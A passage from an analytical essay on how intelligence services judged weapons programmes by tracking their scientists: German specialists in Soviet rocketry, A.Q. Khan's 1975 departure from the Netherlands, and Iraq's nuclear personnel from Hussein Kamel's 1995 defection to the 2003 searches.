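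Keeping a team together may matter as much as recruiting the right individuals. In an appendix to the CIA's summary, a former Peenemünde engineer recalls the British air raid on the V-2 research centre there in August 1943. The raid killed 800 people, including the head of engine development, and his replacement had to learn the job gradually. But the engineer thought fear of more raids did the greatest harm, because it led the centre to scatter its sections among several towns, and the laboratories lost touch with one another. He estimated the total delay at more than four months. He was writing from memory ten years later and could not separate the effect of the deaths from that of the move.

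### How American analysts judged the Germans' part

At first, because there were Germans in the Soviet Union, American analysts could fill gaps in their intelligence by assuming that the Soviets were developing something similar to what German engineers had worked on during the war. The CIA's history of its Office of Scientific Intelligence describes early American reports on several Soviet technical subjects as "simply derivative". A memorandum of 12 October 1949 on Soviet air-to-air missiles, for example, only extrapolated from missiles that the Germans had been working on.

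Starting from German designs was reasonable, but it could not reveal anything that Soviet engineers had thought of themselves. It also made the evidence that the Soviets depended on the Germans look stronger than it was. If an analyst bases an estimate of a Soviet missile on a German design, the resemblance between them isn't evidence of that dependence.

By October 1954, the analysts had much more information from returning Germans. In their estimate that month, they wrote that the Soviet Union had no known guided missile programme when the war ended, and had then thoroughly exploited German staff, equipment and facilities. It had learned the German programme by 1948 and was phasing the Germans out by 1950. The analysts were convinced that the Soviet programme was extensive because so many people and activities were apparently involved, but they could not say how large it was. They also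 had no firm current intelligence on any particular missile.

Perhaps the most useful personnel signal in the estimate was which German missile specialists remained in the Soviet Union. Only about 50 of the roughly 400 were still there, and most of those worked on guidance and control. The analysts also believed the Soviets thought they could manage without the Germans except in some advanced guidance and control systems. A government that sends most of its foreign experts home but keeps those in one speciality probably still needs help in that field.

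The Soviets could have had other reasons to keep someone, however. The security ministry sometimes held outspoken critics up to two years longer than their colleagues as punishment, and guidance experts might have had to stay because they knew more secrets. An analyst who could not rule out these explanations should have treated the 50 as a hint rather than a measurement.

Some independent evidence supports the hint. War on the Rocks reports that the Soviets launched their first V-2, made of German-produced parts, on 18 October 1947. The early launches went badly, and at least one rocket strayed as far as 180 kilometres off course. According to that account, the programme remained "heavily reliant on German scientists", especially guidance specialists. This is probably right for 1947 but harder to accept for the 1950s, when the Soviets had let most of the Germans go.

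The analysts did much worse on dates. In 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have an intercontinental ballistic missile ready for series production in about 1963, or in 1960 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one in August 1957. That December, the CIA (1957) and the other agencies judged in a special estimate that trained Soviet units would probably have up to ten prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The two estimates define readiness slightly differently, but the expected date was now about four years earlier.

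That change came from evidence of Soviet missile tests, not from better information about the Germans. The CIA's *NIE 11-12-55* (1955) explained that the 1954 figures had rested on general evidence of missile activity, including the use of German experience, and on comparisons with the American programme. By December 1957 analysts knew that the Soviets had fired at least 300 short- and medium-range ballistic missiles from the Kapustin Yar test range since the middle of 1953. They also knew of four launches from a newer range at Tyura Tam, two of which had put satellites into orbit.

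According to the December 1957 estimate, German experience had provided "a firm foundation" for Soviet work on ballistic missiles, including guidance, engines and structures. Soviet factories had also started producing an improved V-2 engine, developed by the Germans, in late 1948. But the Soviets had kept the German specialists relatively isolated, and by 1948 the Soviet programme could apparently do largely without them, two years earlier than the 1954 estimate had implied. By contrast, the CIA had called the overall effect of the Germans' work on atomic energy "considerable" in a report that Burr published.

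Two later American accounts roughly agree. *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* describes the captured sites, weapons and scientists as the nucleus of the Soviet programme. *Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972* (1973) reports that most of the Germans had left by 1953 and that later developments were largely the Soviets' own, although Soviet missiles showed traces of the V-2's design for years. These accounts are not entirely independent of the earlier estimates, since all of them come from American intelligence and probably drew on many of the same returned Germans.

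### Who deserved the credit for Sputnik?

The public argument in 1957 was much cruder. After the Soviet Union announced its intercontinental missile that August, the Hamburg newspaper Die Welt reported the views of German scientists who had been forced to work on Soviet missiles. *German Report On Russia's Missile* relates that they had no doubt the test had succeeded. According to the newspaper, the missile was more like a rocket bomber and came from a secret German project called A 9, whose captured plan the Soviets had used "like a Bible".

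This story may have some basis in fact. The 1954 estimate mentions a Soviet committee meeting in 1946, which Stalin reportedly attended, about a German proposal for an intercontinental rocket bomber. But German engineers in the Soviet Union and American scientists had both judged the proposal unsound, and the analysts thought the Soviets had probably reached the same conclusion. The returned Germans could say which plans the Soviets had captured, but they were badly placed to know what Soviet designers had used in 1957, years after most of the Germans had gone home.

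After Sputnik went up in October, much of the Western press credited the Germans because it thought the Russians were incapable of it. East German newspapers insisted that the Germans had played no part. Albring, who had returned to East Germany in 1952 and become a professor in Dresden, thought both sides were exaggerating for their own reasons. He was convinced that the Soviets had developed the rocket that launched Sputnik themselves, and conceded only that the Germans had "supported and helped" the Soviet projects.

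His view was convenient in East Germany, but he did not publish the memoir until 1991, when he no longer faced its censors. He also had a motive to claim more credit than he did. In the foreword to the English edition, its editor gives the Germans more credit than Albring did, saying they took part in designing and developing the missile that ultimately launched Sputnik. Albring's account fits better with the isolation on the island, but it has the same weakness as the story in Die Welt, since he had not seen the Soviet designers' work either.

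## Was A.Q. Khan's move to Pakistan in 1975 a missed warning?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, volunteered, unlike most of the German rocket and atomic specialists, who moved because a government had sought them out. He worked for an Amsterdam laboratory that developed machines for enriching uranium, went to Pakistan on leave at the end of 1975 and did not return. He then headed Pakistan's enrichment project and later sold the technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

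Khan's departure was a weak warning on its own, though it looks like an obvious one now because the Dutch security service had looked into him before he left. People had much better evidence about him in the months before and after, but they either did not pass it on or did little about it.

### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the lighter form, and a bomb needs a much higher concentration. A gas centrifuge, the machine that Max Steenbeck's group had worked on at Sukhumi, separates uranium-235 from the heavier form by spinning uranium gas in a thin-walled cylinder. The two kinds of molecule differ in weight by less than 1 per cent, so one machine separates them only slightly, and a plant pipes the gas through a long series of machines called a cascade.

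Separation improves steeply with speed, but the strength of the cylinder limits the speed. A builder has to find a metal that will not burst, a way to form it into thin tubes, and bearings that will run for years. Gernot Zippe had patented the Sukhumi design in the West, but a patent leaves most of these problems unsolved.

Khan worked on exactly these problems. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), a text from the Dutch radio programme Argos, quotes a secret July 1979 report by government investigators. According to the report's annexes, he studied certain metals for the newest Dutch centrifuge, the 4M, and the welding of the pipes between machines.

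Khan also learned who made the parts. Dutch economics minister Laurens Jan Brinkhorst told the lower house of parliament in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, but had taken contacts with the suppliers and knowledge about them. The government had removed the suppliers' names from the inquiry report before publishing it because together they made a kind of shopping list. A government that knows which firm makes a suitable tube can order it instead of spending years on tubes that fail.

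### Who knew what at the time

Most of the dates below come from a 2005 chronology by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute; a 1979 report by the Dutch parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*); and a 2021 Dutch interior ministry memorandum about Khan's colleague Frits Veerman (Ministerie van BZK, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman*).

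| Date | Event | Who knew then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1972 | Khan joins the laboratory, FDO, in a post with a low secrecy grade | FDO, the economics ministry, and the domestic security service (BVD), which checked his records |
| 18 May 1974 | India tests a nuclear device | Everyone |
| September 1974 | Khan offers his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto | Khan and Bhutto |
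| Autumn 1974 | Khan spends about two weeks translating documents at the enrichment plant in Almelo | The plant |
| Mid-1975 | Khan asks Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings | Veerman |
| 1975 | Veerman telephones FDO's parent company anonymously | A director's secretary |
| 1975 | The BVD investigates Khan's curiosity about the centrifuge project | The BVD |
| August 1975 | Pakistan starts buying parts for its own enrichment project | Pakistan and its suppliers |
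| December 1975 | Khan leaves for Pakistan | FDO |
| September 1976 | Veerman gives the parent company's directors a detailed account | The directors and a BVD official, who was present |
| Mid-1977 | Khan writes to Veerman asking for photographs of secret equipment | Veerman and FDO's directors |
| 1979 | German television reveals the affair | The public |

FDO belonged to the engineering group VMF-Stork and did research for the Dutch side of Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran together. The documents at Almelo described two German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2. The Carnegie Endowment says nobody supervised Khan while he had the documents.

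The sources disagree about when the BVD first took an interest in Khan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own projects. The interior minister told the parliamentary committee in 1979 that a simple administrative check in 1972 had found nothing against Khan, and that Khan's special interest in the project came to light in 1975. The minister had a reason to prefer the later date, because the earlier one would mean that the BVD had watched Khan for about three years without stopping him.

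Khan also seems to have been moved out of his post before he left. In the 2006 debate, the Socialist MP Krista van Velzen asked how somebody could have done this around 1975 without taking legal action. If the purpose was to keep him away from secrets, the move protected only those he had not yet seen.

### What Frits Veerman reported

Veerman was FDO's technical photographer. According to the Dutch inquiry, he said in September 1976 that Khan had asked him to photograph the drawings at Khan's home, and that he had been offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once.

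The only reports anyone made about these approaches before Khan left were two anonymous calls by Veerman in 1975. He told the secretary of a director at the parent company about a foreign colleague, but the interior ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. He rang again when nothing seemed to happen. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but cautiously, because he knew the manager was on good terms with Khan.

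Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his managers while Khan was still at FDO, but the inquiry dated his warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left. The two accounts may be compatible if the inquiry counted only reports that gave a name. Veerman's memory was not always reliable, though. He recalled about thirty interviews with the BVD or the police, while the surviving files show three with the BVD and one with the police.

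A BVD record from July 1979 documents the 1977 letter, so the evidence for it does not depend on Veerman's memory. According to the record, a director had asked Veerman for the letter several times and had told him that it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused and gave his letters from Khan to the BVD. FDO had already dismissed him in July 1978, citing a lack of work. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his reports were the reason for his dismissal and recognised him as a whistleblower.

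### Where the warning was lost

When Khan left, the Dutch had mainly failed to collect information that some people already had. The BVD was investigating a man whose post supposedly kept him away from vital information, and it did not know that he had spent two weeks among the German designs a few months earlier. The BVD could have learned this from the plant. Veerman knew even more, but no one has been able to show that his calls got past the secretary.

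A second failure was that neither the economics ministry, which graded Khan's post, nor the BVD, which based its check on that grade, seems to have asked what he saw from day to day. When FDO needed some manufacturing reports in English, Khan volunteered his wife as translator and took the reports home with his employer's agreement, though some were marked confidential. Brinkhorst said in 2006 that until the early 1970s nobody had regarded centrifuge technology as a proliferation risk. That may explain the low grade in 1972, but it is a poor excuse for the period after India's nuclear test in 1974.

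Even in 1979, officials were playing down what Khan had learned. The interior minister told the committee that Khan's metal studies had not exposed him to vital data, and that nobody was certain he had obtained any. In January 1980, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, 1980). Margaret Thatcher answered that the Dutch inquiry was examining how far the Dutch administration had understood the significance of what Khan was doing.

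The failure to act is clearest from September 1976 onwards. By then a BVD official had heard Veerman's accusations in person, and although Khan was out of reach, the Dutch authorities could still reach his suppliers. The Dutch economic inspectorate did not make targeted checks on firms that might have dealt with Khan until 1979. The inquiry found that 6,500 tubes of a special hard type had left the Netherlands, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague. FDO itself came under criminal investigation for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request.

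Split responsibilities made inaction easier. The economics ministry was responsible for the project's security, and the interior ministry only for the quality of the checks on project staff. Neither had to decide what to do about an employee who passed his check and then behaved suspiciously.

### How the departure looked in December 1975

An official who heard at the time that a Pakistani engineer had gone home on leave and stayed would have had little reason to worry. Foreign engineers often go home for family or a better job, and very few of them are spies.

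As an invented example, suppose that 500 foreign engineers work on sensitive projects in a country and one of them is a spy. In the year the spy goes home, so does one in ten of the others, or about 50 innocent engineers. The spy was ten times as likely to leave as an innocent engineer, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. But because spies are so rare, going home raises the chance that an engineer is the spy only from 0.2 per cent to about 2 per cent.

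| What the official knows | Innocent engineers who fit | Chance that this is the spy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He went home | 50 | 2 per cent |
| He had also asked about work outside his own (true of one in 20) | 2.5 | 29 per cent |
| He had instead asked a colleague to photograph drawings at his home (one in 500) | 0.1 | 91 per cent |

What the BVD knew when Khan left roughly matched the second row, and a 29 per cent chance that he was a spy would have justified asking Almelo and his colleagues about him, though hardly an arrest. What Veerman knew matched the third row. The figures assume that a spy does all of these things, and an official could reasonably have started with a higher suspicion of a Pakistani centrifuge specialist after India's test. But nationality is a crude guide too. In the 2006 debate, Van Velzen said that a minute on the internet had shown her that people from Iran worked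 at Dutch nuclear institutes, and added that it was surely all in order.

The purchases began four months before Khan left, so they could have made his departure a much stronger warning. But someone would have had to connect orders for unusual parts with an absent metallurgist, and there is no sign that anyone in the Netherlands did so in 1975.

The interior ministry's memorandum quotes a book on the affair by Dirk van Delft, who doubts that the Dutch could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously. He thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him. His view seems right for 1975 but is less convincing for the following years, when Khan still needed suppliers and was still asking for photographs.

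### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation on Argos on 9 August 2005. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), he said the Dutch had held off acting against Khan in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him as saying American intelligence "preferred not to arrest the man but to let him go".

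Lubbers was well placed to know, since his ministry was responsible for the centrifuge project's security. The Carnegie Endowment also says that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep monitoring him. But it dates both occasions to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so it does not support the 1975 date. It also published its chronology a month after Lubbers spoke, and may have drawn on his account.

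There are several reasons for doubt:

- Lubbers was recalling events thirty years old, and the claim shifted blame away from the ministry he had run.
- The BVD said that its 1975 investigation had not shown that Khan had obtained vital data, so it is unclear what the police would have arrested him for.
- Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, told parliament that he knew of no source that confirmed the claim.

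Donner's denial is also weak, because the criminal file on Khan had disappeared. The American government neither confirmed nor denied the story. A State Department spokesman said only that the events were "long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*. Lubbers had sat on the parliamentary committee that reported on the case in 1979. Its report mentions no American request, but a public document would be unlikely to mention one.

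An American request is therefore plausible in the late 1970s or the 1980s, but much less so in 1975. If the Americans did make one in 1975, the Dutch understood the warning and chose to watch him.

### The conviction and the missing file

An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence on 14 November 1983. An appeal court overturned the conviction because the summons had gone to the wrong address, a procedural error unrelated to whether he was guilty. The government later said it had not prosecuted him again because a new trial would probably have ended the same way, perhaps with another conviction in his absence.

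When two of the judges from the original trial asked for Khan's criminal case file in 2004, the archive could not find it. The national archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie) examined the loss in *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan* (2005). It thought the archive had probably destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it. Only the hearing record and the judgment survive.

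### What the Dutch inquiry concluded

After the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the affair in 1979, a working group of Dutch officials investigated it. The investigation came late. BVD (1979), the service's own notes, records that Khan's wife had left before anyone could interview her and that a long talk with his brother produced almost nothing new. The parliamentary committee would have preferred independent outsiders, objecting that civil servants were investigating other civil servants' mistakes.

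The working group finished its report in October 1979, and the government sent a version to parliament on 29 February 1980. The report recommended that prosecutors consider a criminal case. Its main text stayed secret until November 2005. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, in the published version the group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power. The group still thought it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him.

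The investigators' secret report of July 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuge technology, but said only that he might have had access to the 4M. Argos argued that the report's annexes proved he had this access, because they listed translating 4M manufacturing reports among his assignments from 1975.

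## What did Iraq's scientists reveal, and where did watching them mislead?

Iraq got Urenco's centrifuge technology from visiting German engineers, whereas Pakistan got it through an employee who returned home. According to *Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, the engineers travelled to Baghdad in August 1988 and presented European centrifuge designs, which the Iraqis copied at once. The group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. By early 1991 Iraq's nuclear programme had several thousand staff.

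American analysts missed most of this. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned Iraq had been much closer than they thought. The WMD Commission, in its *Case Study* for the US president, found that this humbling discovery influenced American assessments for years. In 2002 the analysts made the opposite mistake, concluding that Iraq had revived its defunct programme, partly because of what it was doing with its former nuclear scientists.

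### Hussein Kamel in Amman

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries and controlled its nuclear programme since the late 1980s. On 8 August 1995 he fled to Jordan. In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, he told Time that he had acted in his country's interests and denied having met CIA officials since his flight, though the magazine's sources said he had met them.

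On the evening of 22 August, Kamel talked for about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that was disarming Iraq. Smidovich, also of UNSCOM, took notes, and Zifferero attended for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kamel spoke Arabic and someone from the Jordanian royal court interpreted, so UNSCOM's *Note for the File* may not preserve Kamel's exact words.

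| Field | What Kamel said Iraq had had | What he said was left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Working centrifuges at Rashdiya, a site Iraq had concealed, and studies for a bomb | Blueprints on microfiche, but no continuing work |
| Biological | Mainly anthrax, with agents in bombs and a very few missile warheads | Nothing |
| Chemical | Mustard gas, sarin and the nerve agent VX | Nothing, because he had ordered the destruction himself |
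| Missiles | Soviet Scuds and Iraqi versions of them | Blueprints, moulds and two hidden launchers, but no missiles |

Kamel was not a perfect witness. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspectors' visits, then before they came, and then within a month of their arrival. When Zifferero asked about a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel after August 1990, Kamel answered "no, not true", but Iraq admitted to the programme after his defection. The disagreement may have been partly about words, because Kamel conceded that Iraq had already decided to use its French uranium once the centrifuges were ready.

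Zifferero showed Kamel a document connected with Khidir Hamza, a scientist who had left Iraq, and both men thought it was a forgery. Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar", but he gave little evidence for this and may have had reasons to discredit a former subordinate.

### The boxes on the farm

Kamel's flight changed Iraq's behaviour before he spoke to the inspectors. On 20 August, as the UN teams were preparing to leave Iraq, Iraqi officials led UNSCOM's inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. According to the IAEA, they saw more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes containing documents on every category of weapon, as well as tons of metal. MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported that Baghdad also withdrew an ultimatum to Ekeus that was due to expire on 31 August and invited him to visit.

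Because the Iraqi government could not know how much Kamel would tell, it had good reason to hand over whatever he might reveal and blame him for hiding it. Kamel told the inspectors that the story of documents at his farm was a joke. The Survey Group's findings suggest that both sides left something out. In May 1991 Kamel had given orders to collect incriminating documents and equipment, and to leave at least one set of the nuclear papers with a senior scientist. But Saddam had also given specific directions to hide and preserve nuclear documents.

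Foreign observers learned little from Kamel's move itself, but it frightened his own government into disclosing information. The Survey Group thought the Iraqis cooperated from then on and gave more complete information about the nuclear programme, though they still held back a full set of the German engineers' documents.

Iraq's new openness earned it little trust. In *Misreading Intentions*, a January 2006 review available from the National Security Archive, the CIA faulted its analysts for failing to look at events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would have. Time quotes a passage explaining that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences the people who analyse it.

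The public heard only part of Kamel's testimony. According to *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the American media-watch group FAIR, he was best known for exposing Iraq's deceptions about its biological weapons. In its issue of 3 March 2003, just before the invasion, Newsweek reported that he had told inspectors Iraq had destroyed its weapons. The CIA's spokesman told Reuters that the report was "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!, but UNSCOM's note supports Newsweek. The magazine also reported that the inspectors had kept the claim quiet so that they could bluff Saddam into disclosing more. This was a sensible tactic in 1995, but it meant that people deciding whether to support a war in 2003 had heard Kamel quoted only on Iraq's deceptions.

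Ekeus told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel. Doubt was reasonable, because Iraq had never proved that it had destroyed many of its biological weapons and some of its chemical ones, and inspectors could not account for stocks of the medium used to grow bacteria. But Kamel told the inspectors that he intended to work against the regime, so he had little to gain from saying it had kept no weapons. Anyone who cited him as an authority on what Iraq had hidden needed a reason to reject his account of the weapons' destruction.

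He turned out to be largely right. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the CIA's side of the search, told a Senate committee that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

### What could an interview prove?

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and by late 2002 UN inspectors were back and interviewing scientists. Inspectors have reason to see scientists alone, because a scientist can only repeat the government's account, true or false, when an official is listening. But privacy gives limited protection, because the government knows who went into the room and can question them afterwards. The commission described Iraq's security system as "robust and ruthless". Kamel went back to Iraq in 1996 and died violently soon afterwards. Even an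 Iraqi scientist with nothing to hide might well have refused a private interview.

A scientist's refusal to be interviewed in private can be weak evidence of a secret programme. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a country has one, and guesses that scientists would refuse in 90 per cent of countries with a programme and 80 per cent of countries without one. Out of 100 such countries, scientists would refuse in 63 with a programme and 24 without one, so a refusal raises the probability only from 70 to 72 per cent. If a scientist agrees to talk, it falls to 54 per cent.

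Some American analysts no longer lowered their estimates for Iraq when evidence contradicted them. The commission found that they took such evidence as a sign that Iraq was still concealing its programmes. An analyst who reasoned this way could take a refusal as a sign of fear and a denial as a sign of coaching.

The IAEA's inspectors interviewed Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme, most recently in 2002. According to the CIA (2003), he did not tell them that he had centrifuge documents and parts hidden in his garden. An inspector could have rightly suspected that he was holding something back and still been wrong to infer that Iraq was enriching uranium.

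### The cadre in the October 2002 estimate

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They relied mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, and on Saddam's personal interest in the tubes. They also cited Iraq's efforts to "re-establish and enhance its cadre of weapons personnel", meaning the specialists a weapons programme depends on.

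The Department of Energy thought that the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding it. Since it had rejected the main evidence, it must have given more weight to the rest, including the cadre. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the overall judgment. It thought that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons but that the activities the agencies had detected did not add up to "a compelling case".

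Greg Thielmann, who managed the State Department office that tracked these weapons until September 2002, later told CBS News that there had been no solid evidence that Iraq's top nuclear scientists were reviving the programme. His department had dissented, so his opinion is hardly independent. But other former officials said, more specifically, that the scientists were not doing things, or going to places, that analysts normally associated with nuclear weapons work. If so, the Americans had evidence against a programme, rather like the lecture lists that Rudolf Peierls read in the Second World War.

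The WMD Commission found the agencies' assessments of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons wrong, and blamed the nuclear error chiefly on the aluminum tubes. It did not consider it unreasonable to suspect that Iraq was rebuilding, but it faulted analysts because the suspicion "hardened into a presumption" and they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Even a well-placed spy might not have been able to provide that proof, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop weapons work.

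### Where the nuclear scientists had gone

According to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, the Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. It found that Iraq had officially dissolved its main nuclear weapons organisation in March 1992 and moved many of the staff into state companies, mostly under the Military Industrial Commission, which ran the arms factories. By the late 1990s many of those staff held senior posts.

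| Name | Nuclear work before 1991 | Post in the late 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jafar Dhia Jafar | Head of the main weapons organisation | Presidential adviser |
| Khalid Said | Head of weapon design | Secretary of a committee coordinating industrial projects |
| Mahdi Obeidi | Head of the centrifuge programme | Director general of the Saad Center |
| Faris al-Samarrai | Centrifuge engineer | Director general of the Al Samud State Company |
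| Hikmat al-Jalu | Weapon design group | Director general of the Ibn Sina company |
| Abdullah Kandush | Weapon design group | Head of the atomic energy commission's international division |

One former nuclear scientist said Kamel had wanted to keep the researchers together in case the programme restarted. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the Military Industrial Commission in 1997, said the authorities had placed people according to their skills. The Survey Group found no clear evidence of what the government had intended. It pointed out that some of the work would have preserved useful skills whatever the intent. At Ibn Sina, for instance, chemists purified phosphoric acid and separated rare metals by methods similar to those for extracting uranium.

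Saddam's government prevented scientists from the old programme from leaving their jobs or the country. A former scientist at Iraq's atomic energy commission said that many people were leaving it in 1999 because conditions were poor, until Saddam raised salaries and forbade departures. According to Huwaysh, Saddam began asking after the former nuclear scientists in 2000 and called them "my people". He met nuclear scientists more often in 2001 and 2002, and ordered the head of the atomic energy commission, Fadil al-Janabi, to keep them together so their skills would be available for new projects.

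An outsider who learned of the pay rises, the exit ban and the meetings could easily have mistaken them for signs of a bomb programme. Janabi described monthly meetings with Saddam about air defence, which he called his commission's first priority. Saddam wanted to shoot down the American and British aircraft that patrolled the no-fly zones over Iraq. In about March 2001, when Janabi asked to bring former researchers back to the main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, Saddam refused because the Military Industrial Commission needed them for other programmes.

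Said, the former head of weapon design, was working on a rail gun, which fires a projectile by electric current. He recruited several former colleagues from the nuclear programme for the project, which was secret. The gun's best shot fired a 28-gram piece of plastic at 885 metres per second, and a former scientific adviser to Saddam thought it was ridiculous to consider using it against aircraft. The Survey Group acknowledged that the work could have helped a future weapons programme if the Iraqis had developed it much further. But it found that Said had applied for another job, probably in late 2002, and doubted that he would have needed one if he had been helping to restart the bomb project.

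Huwaysh, a minister who met Saddam, drew much the same inference as the American analysts. In 2001 Janabi and Said asked him to help buy precision machine tools for a project without explaining its purpose. He knew that both men came from the old nuclear programme and that centrifuges require precise machining, so he suspected that Saddam had lost patience with sanctions and was restarting the programme. He admitted that he had no concrete evidence. Iraq had reported the machines to the UN, and the staff who chose them described them as cheap Taiwanese models. Since even Huwaysh misread the gathering of scientists, it is not surprising that foreigners did too.

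The Survey Group relied heavily on interviews, and Iraqis who had just lost a war had good reason to deny that they had been building a bomb. Still, some of them, including Huwaysh, volunteered their suspicion that Iraq had been building one. The physical evidence supported the denials, since investigators could account for Iraq's known uranium and found no working enrichment plant. The United States had sent the team to look for weapons, so the team had no obvious motive to report that there were none.

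### Why a dead programme keeps its scientists

A government with a secret bomb programme has to keep its specialists, but one that has ended its programme may also want to keep them, either to restart later or because it is short of engineers for other work. Saddam had another reason, since Iraq was poor and under sanctions, and its universities were losing professors to better-paid jobs in industry. The table uses invented figures to show that paying nuclear scientists well and stopping them from leaving is weak evidence of a secret bomb programme.

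| What the government is doing | Probability before | Chance that it would keep its scientists in this way | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a secret programme | 30 per cent | 90 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Stopped, but wants to be able to restart | 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Stopped for good | 30 per cent | 50 per cent | 19 per cent |

The evidence counts against the last possibility, but an analyst cannot use it to tell the first two apart, however often it is repeated. Iraq probably belonged in the middle row. Senior Iraqis told the Survey Group that they assumed Saddam would restart the programme once sanctions ended, but the group found no concerted effort to restart it and concluded that his specialists' expertise had decayed. Iran later kept its own cadre, which was ambiguous in much the same way.

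An analyst would have learned more by asking whether people with narrow skills were working together again. To make bomb material, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuges, build thousands of them and produce tons of uranium gas to feed them. That work would probably have taken centrifuge engineers away from their other jobs. But Faris al-Samarrai was running a state company, and the designer Jamal Jafar had reviewed plans for the rail gun. Both told the Survey Group they did not believe Iraq had rebuilt the programme or could have done so.

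### Obeidi's rose garden

After the invasion, Obeidi approached American officials in Baghdad. On 2 June 2003, according to a press report that the Iranian news agency Shana (2003) reproduced, he led investigators to his rose garden, where they dug up about 200 blueprints of centrifuge components, 180 documents and samples of a few sensitive parts. The parts amounted to far less than one centrifuge. The Washington Times (2003) reported that David Kay, a former weapons inspector advising the CIA, said no normal inspection could have found them because they were buried in a barrel.

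Obeidi told the CIA he had hidden the material as part of a secret, high-level plan to rebuild the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. According to Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find*, the White House said the discovery supported its claim that Saddam had concealed weapons programmes, while the IAEA took it as proof that Iraq had never revived its nuclear programme. The two views are partly compatible, since Iraq had concealed the remains of a programme it was no longer running.

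The IAEA had the stronger argument about whether the programme was active in 2002. If Iraqi engineers had been building centrifuges again, they would have had good reason to dig up the blueprints, and Obeidi, who understood them, was still in Baghdad. He said nobody in the government had contacted him about the cache since 1992, though the engineers might have used other copies.

It is less clear who had ordered him to hide it. Obeidi said Kamel had approved in 1991 and Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed the order in 1992. A former weapon designer was very sceptical that such orders existed, and Saddam's former scientific adviser said scientists who kept nuclear material at home were acting on their own. The Survey Group judged that Obeidi had apparently violated the regime's directives.

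Kamel's interview offers some support for Obeidi's account. In 1995 Kamel told the inspectors that people in the military industries had been asked to take documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches". He also said that a man whose name appears in the note as "Mudif Ubeidi" had a lot of information on microfiche. If this was a garbled reference to Mahdi Obeidi, the inspectors had a clue about where to look eight years before the barrel was dug up.

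### After the invasion

After the regime fell, the Americans worried that its scientists would leave. Kerr explains in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* that the Survey Group's last findings, released in April 2005, identified missing weapons scientists as a remaining risk. American programmes to find weapons scientists other work had identified some 400 to 500 relevant people, and a State Department official said the programmes had reached the "overwhelming majority".

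The Survey Group had very few reports of governments trying to recruit the scientists, and no reports that any had succeeded. It knew of only one person from the old weapons programmes who had helped terrorists or insurgents. It judged that the number of specialists who posed a concern was small and shrinking as their skills deteriorated, but warned that one or two people with the right skills could still make a significant difference. Its information was limited because security concerns had forced its staff to stop visiting former weapons sites shortly after the main report came out in 2004.

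## What could a map of Iran's weapons scientists prove?

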